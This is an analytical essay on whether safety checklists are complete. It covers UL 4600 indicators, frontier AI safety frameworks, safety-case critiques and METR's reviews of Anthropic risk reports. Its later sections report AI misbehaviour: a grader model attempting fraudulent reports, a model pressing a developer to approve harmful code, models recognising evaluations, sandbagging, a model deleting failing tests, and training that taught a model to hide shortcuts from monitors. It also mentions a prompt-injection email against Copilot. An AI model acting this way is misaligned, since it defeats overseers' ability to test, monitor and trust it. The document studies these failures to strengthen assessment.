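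In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) compared 480 incidents with provisions of two European laws and an American risk framework. They searched the incident reports for words suggesting that someone had carried out each duty. For 77 per cent of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU's AI Act requires. This method tests whether companies visibly did what a list requires, but not whether doing so would have exposed the failure. The sample also includes incidents from 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act.

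Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial compliance with the monitoring rule in 87.5 per cent of incidents that companies detected themselves, against 5.3 per cent of those that outsiders detected. However, they used the method of detection as part of their evidence of monitoring, so some of the difference follows automatically from how they coded the incidents. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents themselves, which supports the simpler point that incident databases contain mostly what outsiders notice.

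Kumar and colleagues came closest to the dated-list test. They compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents. Every test involves an attacker, but the registry contains 92 safety failures in which nobody attacked the agent, such as the deleted database. The tests also cover only three of the registry's twelve types of entry point. InjecAgent's designers meant it to test one kind of attack, so these gaps are a limit of scope rather than a mistake. But a company that relied on it alone would have no test for the failures without an attacker, which have already happened and in 87 cases caused real harm.

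### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

Assessors usually test a checklist against later failures years after it appears. UL 4600, the American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, makes a similar check part of using its list. The standard was written on the assumption that the list would be incomplete.

The standard, first published in 2020, requires a safety case and supplies long lists of prompts for it, on matters such as unusual road users, bad weather and maintenance mistakes. Some prompts are mandatory, some allow developers to explain why they don't apply, and others are only suggestions. They remind engineers of things that engineers have tended to forget. Developers must still look for hazards beyond the lists, and cannot argue that a car is safe just because they have answered every prompt.

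The standard also calls for safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim or an assumption behind it is probably false. The developers must then investigate and correct the car, the safety case or both. They must also keep the safety case up to date for as long as the cars are in use.

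Suppose the company claims in its safety case that the stop-sign detector completely misses at most 1 stop sign in 1,000. The car's map shows where the signs are, so the company can count how often a car passes one without detecting it. If the fleet passes 20,000 mapped signs a week, the claim allows for an average of up to 20 misses a week.

The threshold has to be higher than 20, or chance alone would often trigger it. If misses are independent and the true miss rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 32 or more in a week is about 0.8 per cent. A threshold of 32 would therefore give a false alarm about once every two and a half years.

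In the first week of winter, the company counts 45 misses and finds that 30 of them occurred in falling snow. Its list of conditions included rain and fog but not snow, so nobody had checked whether the training images contained any. The indicator exposes the omission because it measures misses directly, whether or not anyone suspected their cause. The company can now collect images of snow, keep the cars off the road in snow until it has retrained the detector, and add snow to the list.

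Monitoring recorded assumptions, as AMLAS requires, is less useful for finding gaps in a checklist because it covers dangers the developers already knew about. For example, a car might measure the light level because its pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight.

The indicator can also miss failures. If workers put up a new stop sign and nobody adds it to the map, the count won't include cars that miss it. The misses may not be independent either, since a single faded sign on a busy route could account for all 32. The company would want to know about that sign, but it shouldn't conclude that the detector had become worse everywhere.

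### Rare and irreversible harm

The dated-list test and the indicators both depend on failures that somebody has already noticed. This is acceptable for missed stop signs if most misses do no harm, because the company can learn from hundreds of them. It works poorly for failures that are very rare or irreversible.

If a failure occurs at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. To be 95 per cent confident that a fatal failure happens less than once in 100 million miles, a company therefore needs about 300 million miles without one. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would take almost three years, and a major change to the software could make the earlier miles poor evidence. Estimates of unseen failure classes have the same problem, because they also depend on a record of past failures.

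Near misses provide more data with less harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that older high-risk industries systematically collect reports of them, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers only events that led to harm. California's frontier AI law is broader in one respect, since it requires developers to report some cases where a model deceives them to evade their controls, even if nobody has been hurt.

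Assessors can also use failures that researchers deliberately cause. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data, although Kumar and colleagues found no record of harm to a customer. Their registry contains 285 such demonstrations and reported vulnerabilities, of which only five caused real harm. For each one, an assessor can check whether the activities a checklist requires would have revealed it, without waiting for an attacker to use it.

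These sources still omit any failure that nobody has noticed or thought to demonstrate. Automated monitors miss many problems even in ordinary operation. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38 per cent of the incidents. A monitor that is a model can also misreport what it finds, as OpenAI discovered in October 2026 when one of its automated graders tried to submit fraudulent reports. A checklist's good record against past failures is therefore weak evidence that it covers the causes of irreversible harm, and developers need safeguards against such harm that would work even if the checklist has missed the cause.

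## Completeness in frontier safety frameworks

AI developers' frontier safety frameworks mainly address rare and irreversible harm. Developers took the frameworks' tiered safeguards from biosafety, their order of work from general risk management, and their form of argument from safety cases. None of these sources listed the ways a general-purpose model could cause a catastrophe, so each developer had to write its own list.

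### What the developers borrowed

In 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the four biosafety levels that American laboratories use. At level 1, researchers can work on an open bench with microbes that don't make healthy adults ill, but they may study live Ebola virus only at level 4, behind several layers of containment. Under Anthropic's levels, a model with more dangerous abilities similarly needs stronger protection against theft and misuse.

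Part of the analogy with biosafety levels works well. If an unfamiliar organism closely resembles one that requires biosafety level 4, laboratories must treat it as level 4 until they know enough to reclassify it. Anthropic applied much the same principle in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

For completeness, the differences from biosafety matter more than the similarities. A biologist usually knows which organism they will handle before choosing a laboratory, but a developer has to test a model after training to find out what it can do, and a new tool or a better prompt can later change what it can do. Biosafety levels also rank only one kind of danger, infection. A developer who copies them gets a scale for the strength of safeguards but no method for finding out what else could go wrong.

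Feakins and colleagues compare the developers' tiers with integrity levels such as the ASILs in ISO 26262. They note that industry standards tend to support integrity levels, while AI developers set their own tiers under voluntary commitments. The order of work also differs. A car maker analyses hazards first and then assigns a level to each safety requirement, so the levels are only as complete as the hazard analysis.

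General risk management also depends on identifying the risks completely. Its usual steps are to identify the risks, analyse them, decide which are acceptable, reduce the rest and keep monitoring. A developer can do the last four steps perfectly and still be unprepared for a catastrophe it didn't identify in the first.

### Which risks get onto the lists

The three leading developers choose their risks in different ways:

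| Framework or report | Main risks | How a risk gets onto the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings; automated research and development; chemical and biological weapons | The company writes a threat model, an account of how its models could contribute to a catastrophe |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research | The risk meets five criteria |
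| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | The company traces paths to severe harm and works out which abilities a model would need |

The three lists contain six topics in total if nuclear and radiological weapons count separately. Google DeepMind's list covers all six, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's cover three each. Only chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research are on all three lists. Anthropic's August report has no separate threat model for cyberattacks, but the company tests its models' hacking ability.

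OpenAI's route is the most explicit. It tracks a risk if:

- there is a plausible path to severe harm;
- OpenAI can measure the relevant abilities;
- the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars;
- nobody could do the same harm, on that scale, with the tools of 2021;
- the harm would be sudden or impossible to put right.

OpenAI also keeps a list of research topics that don't yet meet all five criteria, including nuclear and radiological weapons and several ways a model might escape control. If these count, its score rises from three topics to five. A research topic can become a tracked risk when it meets the remaining criteria, so outsiders can at least see what would have to change.

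These criteria are sensible for deciding where to put the most effort, but some of them make the list of risks less complete. For example, a model that slowly shifted public opinion might never cause sudden harm. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 but removed it from the tracked list in 2025 and left it to other policies.

The requirement that a risk be measurable could keep "sandbagging", one of the research topics, off the main list. Sandbagging means that a model deliberately does badly in tests, which makes it hard for developers to measure. It could also make the results for all three tracked risks unreliable.

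Anthropic's approach is more like a safety case than an entrance test. The misalignment part of its *Risk Report* (2026) contains eight numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". This is a claim of completeness, which few checklists contain. The report spends about two pages on it, compared with about nine on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Length is a poor measure of quality, but the completeness claim is probably harder to support because it concerns threats nobody has thought of.

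Anthropic also divides misalignment into known and unknown forms, and the unknown forms into those that pervade a model's behaviour and those that appear only in some contexts. The division between known and unknown is complete by definition. But someone has to list the pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, and that list could be incomplete, so the claim about threat modelling has to justify its completeness.

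### The wider search under the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

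Under the code, developers also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using what they know about the model and similar models. They then decide which are serious and widespread enough to count as systemic. The code separately calls for open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of measuring a chosen ability.

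The code's search for risks starts from what people could lose, as in STPA, rather than from what a model can do. If thousands of teenagers came to depend on a companion chatbot, the harm might count as too gradual under OpenAI's criteria, but a developer going through risks to public health under the code would have an obvious reason to consider it.

However, an instruction to look for other risks can become a catch-all item. A developer could hold a short meeting, find nothing new and record that it had looked. The risks a developer rejected are better evidence of a real search than the ones it accepted. If it considered 60 risks and can explain why it dismissed 50, a reviewer can disagree with particular decisions, which isn't possible when the developer lists only the four risks that the code already names.

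The code's categories also describe who might be harmed, so they don't directly help a developer find problems with the assessment itself. A developer could list every possible harm correctly and then test for each with a method that no longer works.

### Safety cases without a hazard analysis

Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that safety cases for frontier models use the name from safety engineering but leave out much of the method. They consider 13 research papers and company policies and make two main criticisms that bear on completeness.

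The first problem is that developers haven't systematically identified the hazards. Much of this work starts from a few catastrophic capabilities or from a model that schemes against its developers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on catastrophes, which it defines as causing "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model's wrongly specified goal is a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides.

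Safety engineers list hazards first and judge their severity afterwards. If developers leave out everything that looks minor before they make the list, they may leave out the early form of something serious. For example, a coding model that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work has done little harm, but the same habit could do a great deal of harm in a model that maintains a safety monitor. A team that had listed "the model satisfies the check instead of the purpose" as a hazard would have a reason to look for it in the second model as well.

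The other main criticism is that the evidence covers too short a period. Many of the papers use tests on a finished model to assess whether it is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want developers to include choices about training data and methods, and what happens from release until the model is retired.

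They also found gaps in the arguments themselves. In a template for cyber risk, for instance, no argument connects the evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A reviewer would look for defeaters in that missing argument. It might rest on the premise that the testers got the best possible performance out of the model, which is easy to doubt once it is written down.

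The worked example by Feakins and colleagues doesn't fill the gap in hazard identification. They use it to argue that a frontier system will not lead to catastrophic impact, and they examine two hazardous events, a deceptive model and help with weapons. The two events support that conclusion only if there are no others, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that there are many. The example therefore shows how to arrange an argument but not how to find which hazards it should cover. They also cite the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. In the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind states that its process includes systematic risk identification.

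### Priorities and new arguments

The work that Feakins and colleagues criticise gives good reasons for a narrower approach, including that a few catastrophes deserve priority. The reviewers of the American reactor study counted an omission as significant only if it would change the total risk by a factor of two or more. If a few catastrophes make up most of the risk from a frontier model, a developer can leave out hundreds of lesser harms without making a significant omission by this standard. Listing 900 hazards instead of the nine most serious may even reduce safety, if the people responsible spend their time on the 891 lesser ones.

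This argument strongly supports leaving out minor harms, but only weakly supports leaving out unfamiliar causes of major harms, which a developer can't rank until someone has found them. A reasonable compromise would be to search widely for causes, then spend most of the effort on those that could lead to a catastrophe.

The other reason is that new systems need new arguments. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds:

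- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- safeguards would stop it even if it tried;
- it would behave well even though it could do harm;
- developers can rely on the judgement of a trustworthy AI adviser.

An argument about safeguards has to hold even if the model is working against them. Aircraft software engineers have never needed to assume this about a flight computer, so a developer who only followed DO-178C would have no checklist item for it. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field needs new techniques, so this objection is to a stricter position than theirs.

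The charge that the papers ignore development is also only partly fair. Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing to train a model. Buhl, Sett and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). Hilton, Buhl and colleagues include steps during development in *Safety Cases* (2025), and ask how far current training methods encourage deception. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these passages but find them thin. They also object that a separate case for each stage could hide interactions between stages. They seem right about this, because a choice made in training can undermine the evidence that assessors rely on at release.

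Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that developers should write safety cases at all. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A team that must conclude that its system is safe has a reason to stop looking once it has enough support for that conclusion, whereas a team that must estimate the risk can report that it is high or unknown.

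Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing badly done safety cases, which safety engineers call "paper safety". They say a proper case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides could be right about the same document, since every industry has pressure to reach a favourable conclusion and good practice only limits it. Anthropic's report is called a risk report and includes an overall estimate and a list of limitations, but like a safety case, it also argues through numbered claims that the risk is low.

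According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but an AI model can now produce a coherent case that nobody fully understands. They propose that the decision maker write a statement of what they understand, with a register of what they don't. They have designed tests of that understanding but have not yet tried them on decision makers.

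Barrett and colleagues considered the example of an invented robotics company that wants to use a frontier model to write code for robots that work beside people. The company would need to know the developer's argument that the model was safe, but they found that developers don't currently give customers such arguments. A customer who compiles a hazard list must therefore guess at the failures inside the model. The researchers also identified attacks on the assurance process itself as a route to harm, which a list of dangerous capabilities could easily leave out.

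### Models that recognise a test

Two recent kinds of failure affect the assessment itself, and the standards for aircraft and car software have no clear counterpart for either. One is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs that it might be in an evaluation.

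This figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, or even that it usually decided it was in a test. An honest model might well notice that a scenario looked artificial. But the figure undermines a premise of older testing, that a system behaves the same whether or not someone is assessing it. Engineers rarely wrote this premise down, because a brake controller responds to the pedal's movement regardless of the reason for it.

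A simple calculation shows how much can depend on it. Let *p* be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, *q* the rate when it does, and *s* the share of runs in which it suspects one. Then

observed rate = s × q + (1 − s) × p

Suppose a model never misbehaves in tasks it classifies as tests, but misbehaves in 5 per cent of all others. If it classifies 96 per cent of test runs as tests, assessors will see misbehaviour in 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 per cent of runs. If it classifies only 10 per cent of real tasks as tests, users will see misbehaviour in 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 per cent of tasks, more than twenty times the rate in testing.

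The assessors could discard every run in which the model mentioned a test, but that would leave only 40 of the 1,000. With no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs, they could normally be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 0.3 per cent. With 40 runs, they could rule out only rates above about 7 per cent. Those 40 might also be untypical, and the model might have suspected a test without writing it down.

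A dispute between Anthropic and AISI shows the difficulty. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 pressed a real software developer to approve harmful code. Anthropic and AISI agree that it was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of evaluation explains the improvement. More tests of the same kind won't settle this, because both explanations predict good results.

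The best-known precedent is the Volkswagen emissions case. In 2015, American regulators accused the company of installing software that detected the official laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and the length of the drive. The cars used their full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment.

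American rules had banned "defeat devices" like Volkswagen's for decades, so there is a precedent for systems that recognise tests and behave differently during them. Someone adapting a checklist from ISO 26262 alone would not have found it, because emissions rules are outside functional safety. The precedent is only partial because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the function on purpose, and an inspector with the source code could in principle have found it. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and an inspector could not find this by reading the code.

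The European regulators' remedy of adding tests on real roads still applies to AI. Developers can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. They can also run each scenario in two versions, one that is obviously a test and one that is disguised. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the obvious versions and 6 per cent of the disguised ones, recognising a test probably affects its behaviour. If the rates are equal, the result is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that the disguise worked.

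Psychologists can detect deliberate underperformance by checking whether someone scores worse than chance. Someone who guesses every answer on a test of 100 two-option questions will get about 50 right. A score of 35 or lower would happen by luck less than once in 500 attempts, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Assessors can use the same check on a model, though it won't detect one that underperforms by scoring about 50.

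Developers have begun to include these problems in their assessments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in a subsection of its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic lists, as one limitation of its argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Recording a limitation is better than omitting it, but it would count as "named only" on a checklist until developers also had to measure its effect.

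### Training that removes the evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and assessors read it for signs of trouble. Developers also commonly use one model to monitor another's actions, reasoning or both. The second failure class arises when training makes this evidence less informative without removing the behaviour it used to reveal.

Google gave an example in October 2026 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google presents the accident as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

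Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions 90 of those shortcuts in its reasoning. After training with a similar penalty, it still takes 100 shortcuts but mentions only 35. An assessor who relies on the reasoning would report that shortcuts had fallen from 9 to 3.5 per cent of tasks. The developers might conclude that the training had worked and use more of it.

The assumption that correcting a fault leaves the test as reliable as before fails here. When a programmer repairs an error that a test revealed, the program doesn't become better at hiding other errors from the test. Training a model can have this effect because it makes whatever changes reduce the penalty, and hiding a shortcut may reduce the penalty as well as avoiding one would.

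Aviation has a near-precedent in how it treats people. If an airline punishes pilots for the mistakes they report, it will soon receive fewer reports, whether or not they make fewer mistakes. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report many unintentional violations in confidence and avoid a penalty. The people who designed that scheme understood that a source of evidence needs to be protected from efforts to correct the problems it reveals. Someone compiling a checklist from the aircraft software standard alone would not find this idea, because it belongs to the rules about crews.

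A machine-learning checklist could include an objective such as "Developers show that no training signal depended on the reasoning that assessors read." To meet it, developers would have to check the training records, because such a signal can be introduced by accident, as the penalty was in Google's case. They could also plant tasks in which a shortcut leaves a trace in the files, then compare the number of shortcuts the model takes with the number it mentions in its reasoning. If the gap grows from one version of a model to the next, the reasoning has become weaker evidence.

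This case best supports Feakins and colleagues' demand for evidence from the whole life of a system. The damage happens in training, before anyone writes an argument about deployment. An assessor who sees only the finished model would find clean reasoning and could not tell whether the model had stopped taking shortcuts or had only stopped mentioning them. Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers consider the risk of less readable reasoning before choosing a new type of model.

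*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes AISI's measurements of the properties that let a monitor catch a model doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A checklist that accepts readable reasoning as evidence therefore needs a date on that item and a fresh check for each new model.

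### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside reviewer can notice omissions that a developer has missed or has reason to overlook. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers the argument about misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July.

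They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. An argument from limited ability can't be reused for a more capable model, even if every other part of the report stays the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reader might think there is a 20 per cent chance that the risk is high. If an assessment reports "low" 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 60 per cent of the time when it is high, a "low" result reduces that chance only to about 14 per cent. Testing the assessment on planted faults, such as models trained to misbehave, could help replace the invented 60 per cent with a measured figure.

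The reviewers based part of their assessment on evidence missing from the public report, including examples that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have checked every claim against its stated support and still formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

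The October review is one of several. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the case for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that models up to Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR reviewed the same subject again in November, with much greater access, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

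| Review | What METR could see | Did it agree with the conclusion? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage | The unredacted report and other materials | Yes | Several supporting claims were weak |
| May, automated research | Additional non-public materials | Yes | The evidence in the report was inadequate |
| October, misalignment | The internal report only | Yes, as a best guess | The methods might not detect a higher risk |
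| November, automated research | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Yes | The models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR agreed with the overall conclusion all four times but also criticised the support for it each time. Reporting only the agreement would be accurate, but it would leave out the criticism, which is most useful for improving the next report.

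The November reservation is particularly relevant to a framework because developers use such thresholds to decide when to take extra care. A model can reach a threshold while the risk is still low, so an assessor needs to check the threshold separately from the overall estimate of risk.

Greater access did not give the public much more to check. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, since publishing the details could add to the risk. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers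 can at least see which parts of the argument rely on METR's word.
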